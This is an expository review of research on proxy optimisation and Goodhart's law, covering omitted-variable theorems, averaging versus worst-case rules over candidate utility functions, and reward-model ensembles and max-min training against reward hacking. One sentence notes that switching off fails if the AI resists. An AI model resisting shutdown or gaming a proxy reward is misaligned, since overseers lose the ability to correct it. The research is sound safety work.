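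Units cause less trouble, because a difference of one point always multiplies the odds of preferring an answer by about 2.7. Models trained on the same choices therefore have roughly the same unit, and averaging them is reasonable. Models trained on the choices of different groups may have different units. If a careful group picks the better of two answers 95 per cent of the time and a hurried group with the same values picks it 70 per cent of the time, the fitted utility gaps between the answers are about 2.9 and 0.85 points. Averaging the two models then gives the careful group about three and a half times as much influence as the hurried group, even though both care equally about the answer.

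## When the candidates leave out something that matters

A common scale makes the candidate utility functions comparable, but it doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) writes that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

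The ignored variables at risk are those that use up resources the optimiser can use elsewhere, such as money, land or people's attention.

### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of attributes, each with a lower bound, and people's true utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. People give a robot a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

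If the robot's changes converge on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness and the world starts with 3 of each.

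| State | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The robot uses up the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | **6.58** |
| It trades away some beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It trades away more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End, with a lower bound of 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, with a lower bound of −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The first step helps, so someone who checked the results early would think the proxy was good. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger sacrifice of beauty than the last. When the lower bound on beauty moves from 0 to −10, the robot lowers beauty by ten points to gain only 0.07 of happiness. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, so without a lower bound on beauty, the loss would have no limit.

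Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually make true utility arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or lowers utility below u.

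The condition can fail. In another of Neth's examples, the resource constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x the robot gives up frees up resources for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so ignoring x does no harm. Omissions are dangerous when trade-offs get worse as they continue, either because each extra unit gained is worth less or because it requires giving up more.

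### A better condition

Neth accepts the warning but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it is too weak. If the world in the first example starts with 2 of each attribute, optimising the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds, yet people end up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero.

The second reason is that compactness is too strong, since it rules out every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility never falls below some number, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint has at least that utility. Those states stretch downwards without end, so they don't form a compact set. But squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1, with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), doesn't change the ranking of states, and the robot still does the same kind of damage.

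Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts with 2 of each.

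Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks the states, so it avoids the problems of scale from the last section. It also seems easy to satisfy, because most people think the present world contains things that no one measures well and no amount of other goods could replace.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A utility function broad enough to capture everything that matters is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down will eventually mislead. We can't tell from these theorems how soon the harm begins.

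### A missing trade-off

A proxy can rise with every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades those attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Optimising one at least leads to an undominated state, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. However, for any undominated state, however little people value it, some proxy of this kind leads there. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

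How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In the happiness and beauty example, a proxy that weights happiness three times as heavily as beauty leads to a true utility of 6.23, not far below the best possible 6.64. Beauty falls to zero only if the weight on happiness is at least 19 times too high. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

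### A mixture of wrong functions

Armstrong's answer to Goodhart's law is to average many candidate utility functions instead of relying on a single proxy. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks why that should help. If a nearly right function is unsafe to optimise hard, a weighted sum of such functions is just another nearly right function. The sum may be closer to the truth than its parts and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem supports him when every candidate omits the same thing. If none of them includes beauty, their average doesn't either, and optimising it drives beauty to its lower bound.

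Demski grants that averaging is best with ideal beliefs, but he doubts that any program will have them, because a program is a small part of the world and can only hold a model far simpler than the world itself.

Guarantees for Bayesian methods usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the correct hypothesis is among those the agent considers. If it isn't, the agent's credences may keep swinging between candidates indefinitely as conflicting evidence comes in.

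Demski would like a guarantee that doesn't depend on realizability, such as *calibration*, meaning that the agent's estimates have no systematic error that it could learn to correct. Suppose the options an agent scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower its scores for such options and might instead choose one it scores at 0.989. Bayesian updating doesn't ensure this kind of correction. But even a calibrated agent can't learn how wrong it is about extreme options it has hardly ever tried.

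Demski's next objection applies even when the correct function is on the list. Credences set the rates at which the agent will trade one candidate's score for another's, but they don't reserve a share of the results for any candidate. Suppose the correct candidate has a credence of 0.4, six wrong ones have 0.1 each, and all scores lie between 0 and 10.

| Plan | Correct candidate (0.4) | Each wrong candidate (0.1) | Average | Minimum |
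|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | **6.0** | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 3 | 5.8 | **3** |

Averaging picks the first plan, even though that plan has the lowest possible utility under the correct function and the agent considers that function four times as likely as any other.

Demski puts the threshold for safety at one half, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the credence in the correct candidate, and suppose that some plan scores 10 under it. That plan has an average of at least 10p, so the plan that the agent chooses must have one too. If the chosen plan scores t under the correct candidate, its average is at most p·t + 10(1 − p). Therefore

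t ≥ 10·(2 − 1/p).

A credence of 0.9 in the correct candidate guarantees a score of at least 8.9, and a credence of 0.6 guarantees 3.3, but a credence of 0.5 or less guarantees nothing. The calculation also assumes that every candidate has the same range. If a wrong candidate's scores could run up to 1,000, even a credence of 0.9 in the correct one would guarantee nothing.

### Armstrong's replies

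In the discussion under Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, but thought he could get it by construction. His research uses a defined procedure to build a person's utility function from her preferences, and whatever the procedure produces is correct by definition. The correct function is therefore in the set if the set is large enough. Demski answered that he would still rather start from methods that don't assume realizability, because they don't need such an enormous set and fit better with the fact that people don't exactly have a utility function. He added that he might not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point. Armstrong's procedure formally removes the problem, but a person could still look at the function it produced and find that it left out something she cares about.

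His second reply is that the utility function only has to give a low score to any problem that comes up, so nobody has to foresee every problem in advance. This is a much easier standard to meet, though it only helps if the agent's model of the world contains the thing that is going wrong.

The third reply concerns the threshold of one half, which Armstrong says applies only if the correct utility function is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable causes steep losses, an agent that maximizes the average will protect that variable. Suppose the agent divides 100 units of money between seven projects, each of which matters to one candidate. If each candidate's score is the logarithm of the money its project gets, the best division gives each project a share equal to the credence in its candidate, which is 40 units for the correct candidate's project and 10 for each of the others.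 Demski made the same point about the weighted Nash product, which would never reduce one candidate to zero for the sake of the others.

Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but was reluctant to make it about resources. He preferred to rely on the fact that all the plausible candidates are attempts to generalise from the same data. They should therefore agree about a lot, which makes it hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. He wasn't sure this was enough.

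Their views ended up fairly close. Both think that extra information about the shape of people's values reduces Goodhart problems, though Armstrong said it was unclear whether this information could remove them. His third reply seems right about candidates on the list, but a variable that isn't on the list gets no money under either the linear or the logarithmic scores.

### What the minimum protects

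The minimum does better than the average in the table above. It picks the second plan because the first scores 0 under the correct candidate. Without that candidate, the six that remain all score the first plan at 10 and the second at 3, so both rules choose the first plan, as does any other rule that respects the Pareto principle. The minimum is then no longer a lower bound on the true score.

The same is true in the model with shared resources. Suppose an attribute is above its lower bound and no candidate includes it. The agent can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise every attribute that the candidates do include. This increases every candidate's score, so the average and the minimum both increase.

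We can add a third attribute, knowledge, to happiness and beauty to show how an unlikely candidate differs from a missing one. The constraint becomes 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30, and no attribute can fall below 0. One candidate counts only happiness and another only beauty, with equal credences. We can then add a third candidate that counts only knowledge, with a credence of 0.01.

| Candidates | What averaging leads to (happiness, beauty, knowledge) | What the minimum leads to |
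|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty | 3.86, 3.86, 0 | 3.86, 3.86, 0 |
| Happiness, beauty and knowledge | 3.86, 3.86, 0 | **3.32, 3.32, 3.32** |

With two candidates, both rules lead to the same state, and knowledge disappears. When a third candidate that values knowledge is added, taking the minimum protects knowledge fully, while averaging still gives it nothing. In this example, averaging protects knowledge only if the third candidate has a credence above one in thirty.

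Taking the minimum can also delay the damage from an omission. Demski pointed out in the discussion that unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones, and that their scores vary more between candidates. The plan with the highest average is therefore likely to be unfamiliar. Suppose there are five equally credible candidates, and a familiar plan scores 8 under all five. For unfamiliar plans, each candidate's scores follow an independent bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

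| Number of unfamiliar plans | Typical best average | Typical best minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

An agent that searches 10,000 unfamiliar plans will usually abandon the familiar one if it averages the candidates' scores, and keep it if it takes the minimum. If it searches a million, it will usually abandon the familiar plan under either rule. Suppose the correct function is not among the candidates. If it also scores the familiar plan at 8, but its scores for unfamiliar plans are unrelated to the candidates', the plan the agent switches to is worth only 5 on average. Real candidates often share mistakes, so an agent that takes the minimum would switch after searching fewer plans.

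One commenter described a weaker requirement than realizability, which suits the minimum well. The correct function doesn't have to be among the candidates, as long as each plan it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one of them. For example, a candidate that assigns value to wetlands for preventing floods will give a low score to a plan to drain them, even if no candidate includes the birds that live there. An averaging agent can't rely on this, because high scores from the other candidates may outweigh a single low one.

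If a designer added a candidate for every variable that could conceivably matter, an agent that took the minimum over all of them would do nothing, because almost any action makes some conceivable variable worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result. People who want the best guarantee against whatever a robot might do should switch it off at once, because in the worst case it destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They find this unsatisfying, so for their later results they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as needed to increase something in the proxy.

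### Revising the list

People can get steady improvements from an efficient robot by changing the proxy as they go, at each stage including the attributes that add the most true utility per unit of resources. Suppose the world in the two-attribute example starts with 2 of happiness and 4 of beauty, for a total of 6. A small amount of resources then adds four times as much happiness as beauty, so happiness is a good proxy until both attributes reach 3.32, where the robot should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this process leads to the best possible state if the robot can hold everything outside the proxy fixed and people always pair the attribute that has the most to gain with the one that has the least.

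Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. If they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. He suggests instead optimising the best proxy available and stopping when things get worse. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. The policy also fails if the AI system resists being switched off.

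The list may also need to change because the agent's own understanding has changed. Armstrong calls one version of this problem *model splintering*. Suppose designers train a system to make people happy and use smiles as the measure. In training, happy people smile and unhappy people don't, so there seems to be only one goal. If the system later finds a way to make people smile without making them happy, smiles and happiness become two separate candidates. Until then, there was no reason to list happiness separately. A system that noticed the split could add the new candidate and treat the choice between them as open.

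A commenter on Demski's post suggested deliberately looking for missing candidates. Suppose someone is caring for a pet alien and thinks of an unusual plan that should make it very happy. Before acting on the plan, she could try to invent a new account of what the alien needs that fits everything she has seen so far but implies the plan would kill it. If she succeeds, she adds that account to her list of candidates.

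The choice of rule then matters again. Suppose the plan is worth 10 if the old accounts are right and −100 if the new one is, while doing what she usually does is worth 5 either way. An averager rejects the plan if her credence in the new account is above one in 22. Someone who takes the minimum rejects it no matter how far-fetched the new account is. A person with enough imagination can invent such an account for almost any plan.

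### Asking for help and staying close to what is known

The same commenter thought that an agent should ask its overseer about any plan that does very badly under even one plausible candidate. Demski replied that at some point the burden of asking more questions will outweigh the benefit, and the agent will then optimise whatever mixture of candidates remains. Questions can rule out candidates, but they add a missing one only if the overseer mentions something the agent hadn't considered.

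Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter combine asking with a worst-case rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent is uncertain which model of the world is correct, and each model predicts both what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent adds models in order of credence, highest first, until their total credence passes a set level. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. If five models have credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, a level of 0.9 keeps the first three and a level of 0.98 keeps the first four. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe.

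Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. Past observations are equally consistent with a model in which the new event is harmless and one in which it reduces the reward to zero forever. The agent therefore keeps considering both models, and the worst-case rule makes it avoid the event. Over time, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

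This is the strongest protection against omissions discussed here, because nobody has to name the missing variable. It still assumes realizability, meaning that the agent's set of models includes the true one, although that set is very broad. The set must also include the pessimistic alternatives that make the agent cautious. The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run as defined. The protection also covers only new kinds of events, so if the mentor has been slowly damaging something valuable that no one measures, the agent may continue to do so.

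Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation itself, for example with quantilizers. These limit expected harm, including harm to attributes that the candidates omit. A commenter on Demski's post was sceptical, because even the best 1 per cent of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that a quantilizer samples actions or plans, not arrangements of atoms. If the reference policy is a robot making random movements, the best 1 per cent of those movements are still fairly harmless.

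An averager with good enough beliefs would sometimes stay close to familiar options without being told to. In an example from the *AISC team report*, every action's proxy score contains an error whose typical size varies between actions in a way the agent can't see. A very high score then mostly indicates a large error, so actions with moderately high scores have the highest expected true value. An agent that knew how the errors were distributed would choose one of those actions. The project team's best guess is that an agent's prior has to contain everything its designers know about where the proxy might fail, including rules as simple as not killing people.

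## Average and worst-case rewards in trained AI systems

Researchers have tried several of these rules on trained systems, from simulated robots to language models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She considers only maps with dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function has no sensible value for lava. When the robot later finds lava on its shortest route, it may drive into it.

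### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. They assume she is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Let T be the true reward that the robot earns on those maps when it follows the written function. Then

P(written function | true function) = exp(k·T) / Σ exp(k·T′)

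where the sum runs over every function she might have written, T′ is the true reward that each would earn, and k measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a credence for each candidate true function.

Suppose Alice could have written either a function that penalises grass or one that ignores it. If grass is bad, the two functions lead to true rewards of 10 and 6. If grass is harmless, they lead to 8 and 10, because avoiding it makes the route longer. With k = 1, she would choose the function that penalises grass 98 per cent of the time if grass is bad and 12 per cent of the time if it is harmless. A robot that initially considers both possibilities equally likely and receives that function is then 89 per cent sure that grass is bad.

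The robot learns nothing about lava this way, because a function that penalises lava and one that rewards it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so their relative credences don't change. Suppose a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that averages will cross the lava to save time, while a robot that takes the minimum will go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because, as in this example, it ignores the uncertainty they had worked to estimate. Armstrong would keep averaging but change the candidate functions. If lava might be worth −100, 0 or 10, because accidents destroy more than lucky finds add, the average is −30 and the averaging robot goes round too.

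### One minimum per path or one per step

The robot can't check every candidate function, so it draws a sample according to its credences and plans for the worst function in that sample. It can pick one worst function for the whole path or pick again at each step.

Suppose a short path crosses one patch of mud and one of sand. One sampled function scores them at 5 and −5, and another at −5 and 5. The whole path scores 0 under both functions, so its minimum is 0. If the robot instead takes the minimum at each step, it gets −5 twice, for a total of −10. If a detour over dirt scores −2 in total, the robot takes the short path when it compares the minimums of whole paths, and the detour when it takes the minimum at each step.

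The stepwise total can never be higher than the whole-path minimum, and in this example it is lower than the score from either sampled function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise rule substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, even though its caution looks unjustified. They suspect the reason is that the sample is small. Suppose that half of all plausible functions penalise each of three unfamiliar terrains, independently, and the robot samples five functions. The chance that at least one sampled function penalises all three terrains is 49 per cent. The stepwise rule only needs each terrain to be penalised by at least one sampled function, and the chance of that is 91 per cent.

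Both versions need a reference point for the same reason that reward models need their constants fixed. The robot can set its starting state to 0 under every function, set its average behaviour on the training maps to 0, or adjust each function for the total reward available on the map. Using the training behaviour worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps.

In the main tests, lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot touched it. A robot that took the stepwise minimum touched lava in fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a target.

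The comparison did not include a robot that averaged over the same functions, so it is better evidence for doubting the written reward than for taking the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

### Five reward models instead of one

*Overoptimisation* occurs when developers optimise a language model against a reward model and the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. An ensemble of reward models gives developers several candidate reward functions, usually with equal credence.

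Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean minus a multiple λ of the variance between models. Here are three made-up answers, each with scores from five models, and λ = 0.5:

| Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | **2** |
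| 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | **3** | 1 | −5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | **3** | −1 | 1 |

If the majority is right each time, the answers are worth 2, 1 and 4. The mean doesn't separate the overrated second answer from the excellent third one. The two cautious rules avoid the second answer, but they also pass over the third because one model scores it lower than the others do.

In the experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judgement. It chose between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and five much smaller models learned from its choices. The smaller models differed only in their random seeds, which determined the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues reversed 25 per cent of the choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

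They then optimised a language model's answers in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n up to 12,500. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself.

With best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules beat the typical single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean data and 75 per cent with noisy data, as scored by the large model. The mean began to overoptimise on the noisy data, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. So most of the improvement on clean data came from using five models, regardless of the rule, and the two more cautious rules became useful when the training data contained errors.

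In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the relative entropy between the trained language model and its starting point. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, and the answers were then noticeably worse.

### Errors that every model shares

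Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

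On data like the training data, the accuracy of the 25 models varied by about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, because the language model moved towards answers unlike those in the training data.

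Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles with different pretraining did better than those with only different fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the undetermined constant in each model's rewards by pulling the rewards in each training pair towards a total of zero. They found that taking the minimum reward across an ensemble worked less well than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

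One likely reason is noise. Suppose the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of five models then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.45. The minimum is about 1.16 too low on average, which doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every answer, but its error also varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.67. The minimum therefore ranks answers less reliably unless some models occasionally overestimate by a large amount, as they may have after training on Coste and colleagues' noisy data.

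Neither averaging nor taking the minimum removes an error that all five models share, and partly shared errors are nearly as bad. When the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, averaging all five reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8 per cent.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported in 2022 that ensembles didn't help, and suggested that shared pretraining was the cause.

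The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues measured it with the same large model that had supplied the preference labels for training, so their test could not penalize an ensemble for copying that model's mistakes. Human judgement of the finished answers can reveal such mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues approximated human judgement with a larger reward model and a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

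### Cheaper ensembles and later pessimistic models

Training and running five separate reward models takes a lot of computation, so later work has looked for substitutes that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three small output layers. In reinforcement learning, this network performed about as well as three separate models, while a single model showed the usual rise and fall in answer quality. This experiment also used a larger reward model in place of people, so it doesn't show whether the three outputs share more errors that people would notice than separate networks would.

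*UMM-RM* (2025) proposes a reward model assembled from specialised parts and summarises several other approaches. In one comparison, ensembles whose members each had small trainable additions throughout a shared network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final layer. Another approach averages the models' internal parameters to obtain a single model. The merged model takes little compute to run, but it produces only one score, so there is no minimum to take.

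Hahami and colleagues list some newer ways to be pessimistic. Researchers have fine-tuned a reward model to give lower scores where it is uncertain, trained a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards and then optimised the lower part of that range, and had a stronger language model judge uncertain cases. The last method resembles asking an overseer for help. Unlike taking the minimum, it can replace a wrong score with a better one, although the stronger model may make the same mistakes.

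### One formula for three ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues also explain that the three rules in Coste and colleagues' comparison are all cases of the entropic rule, in which an opponent is penalized for distorting the credences. The rule becomes the mean when β is very large, the minimum as β approaches 0, and the variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β), when the scores follow a bell curve.

Each rule therefore makes an assumption about the reward model's errors. The mean is appropriate if an opponent has almost no room to distort the credences. Hahami and colleagues recommend it when training already keeps the language model close to its starting point. Taking the minimum assumes that the reward could be arbitrarily wrong within the range of the ensemble. The minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are alike, which they attribute to its discarding all but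 the lowest score. The variance penalty assumes a bell curve, and they take its success in practice as a sign that real ensembles are roughly symmetrical.

Dropping that last assumption reverses the order of our made-up answers. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full entropic rule gives 1.2 to the answer that one model overrates and 0.6 to the answer that one model underrates, whereas the variance penalty gave them −5 and 1. The entropic rule does not penalize a single very high score, because an opponent who wants a low value ignores it.

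Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Five scores are hardly enough to estimate the variance either, with a typical error of about 71 per cent.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the weight on relative entropy in training, which would leave no separate λ to tune, though they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not match. Coste and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this suggestion, because their weight of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether the suggested value improves a trained system. Their approach also requires reward models whose uncertainty estimates match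 how often they are wrong, which standard training doesn't ensure.

### All rewards with a given correlation to the proxy

An ensemble can protect only against errors on which its members disagree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the minimum over a much larger set of reward functions. The method requires one proxy reward, a reference policy, and a number r for how closely the proxy tracks the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan introduced this way of describing proxies in 2025.

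We first rescale the proxy P so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The candidates are all reward functions R that have the same mean and standard deviation there and a correlation of r with P. Any of them can be written as

R = r·P + √(1 − r²)·E

where the error E has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P.

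Now consider a new policy with mean proxy reward m. For each state and action, let L be the new policy's visit frequency divided by the reference policy's. The average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, written χ², measures the squared distance between the two policies. We can write L − 1 = m·P + D, where m·P is the part of the change that follows the proxy and D is the remainder. Since D is uncorrelated with P, the average of D² is χ² − m².

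The new policy's mean score under E equals the average of D·E under the reference policy. This average is lowest when E is exactly opposed to D, so that the error is worst wherever the policy has made changes that the proxy doesn't explain. It is then −√(χ² − m²), which makes the lowest score under any candidate

r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²).

Liu and colleagues give a longer derivation of this formula. The reference policy scores 0 under every candidate, so the formula is also a lower bound on the new policy's improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound holds only if the value of r is right and the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy doesn't.

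Suppose the correlation r is 0.4 and the new policy's mean proxy reward m is 2. If χ² is 4.5, the guarantee is 0.8 − 0.917 × 0.707, or about +0.15. If χ² is 9, it is 0.8 − 0.917 × 2.236, or about −1.25. Both policies have the same mean proxy reward, but only the one closer to the reference policy is certain to improve on it. With these values of r and m, the guarantee is positive only if χ² is below 4.76, and χ² can't be less than m², which is 4.

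In a smaller example of the penalty, the reference policy chooses each of four actions equally often, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A policy that always takes the first action and one that alternates between the first two both have a mean proxy reward of 1. Alternating guarantees an improvement of 0.4 over the reference policy. Always taking the first action could do as badly as −0.90, because a reward function that scores the first two actions at −0.90 and 1.70 is also consistent with r = 0.4. The two actions have the same proxy reward, so choosing only one of them worsens the worst case without raising the mean proxy reward.

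Quantilizers do surprisingly badly by this standard. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of the reference policy's actions has m = 0.80 and χ² = 1. Its guarantee is about −0.23 when the correlation r is 0.4, and is positive only when r exceeds 0.6. The quantilizer's original guarantee doesn't apply here, because hidden errors can raise the true reward as well as lower it.

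Averaging over the same candidates, by contrast, gives r·P if an error is as likely to favour an action as to count against it, because E then averages to 0 everywhere. An averager should then maximise the proxy, like the agent that makes pieces of metal instead of nails. She could avoid this by giving more credence to errors that count against an action, but the correlation alone gives her no reason to do so.

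### Max-min training in five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues compare their max-min method mainly with ORPO, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. ORPO maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², so it penalises any departure from the reference policy, including the part that follows the proxy.

The proxy reward in each of the five tasks has a different fault. In a traffic simulation, where automated cars merge into human-driven traffic, the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes. In a pandemic simulation, it omits the political cost of lockdowns. In an insulin-dosing task, it counts the expected cost to the patient but not the health risk. In a tomato-watering task, it gives the robot a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. For a chatbot, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, used in place of one with 8 billion.

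The true returns below are in each task's own units. The worst-case returns are in standard deviations and leave out states that the reference policy never visits. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Task | True return: reference policy | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −750 | −19,600 | **−268** |
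| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | **−11.0** | −5,310,000 | **−63** |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | **−48,200** | −27.5 | **−1.7** |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | **9.10** | 8.24 | −1.51 | **−1.37** |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | **16.51** | 16.32 | −1.84 | **−0.10** |

Max-min had the higher worst-case return in all five tasks, while ORPO had the higher true return in three. In the pandemic task, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is the failure both methods are meant to prevent.

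Part of the difference comes from how well each method estimates L. Both must estimate it in every task except the chatbot, and in the more complex tasks they train a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's classifier as thoroughly as their own, ORPO's worst-case return usually improved. In the tomato task it reached −1.09, better than max-min. They argue that max-min less often enters states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. By their figures, this would put max-min ahead only if the reward in such a state could be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations.

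Every worst-case return in the table is negative, which is a more serious problem. The reference policy's worst-case return is 0 by construction, and a perfect max-min learner could always match that by copying the reference policy. Max-min training therefore produced an agent that did worse than the reference policy on the measure it was trained to maximise. The max-min formula may be right, but the training procedure did not find the best policy under it.

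A version with a smaller set of candidates did better. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Over that set, its worst-case return was +0.20 in the traffic task and +0.65 in the pandemic task. Its true return was −675 in the traffic task and −9.9 in the pandemic task, where it beat every other method. Omitted variables remain a problem for this version, because its worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the true reward's features, including ones missing from the proxy.

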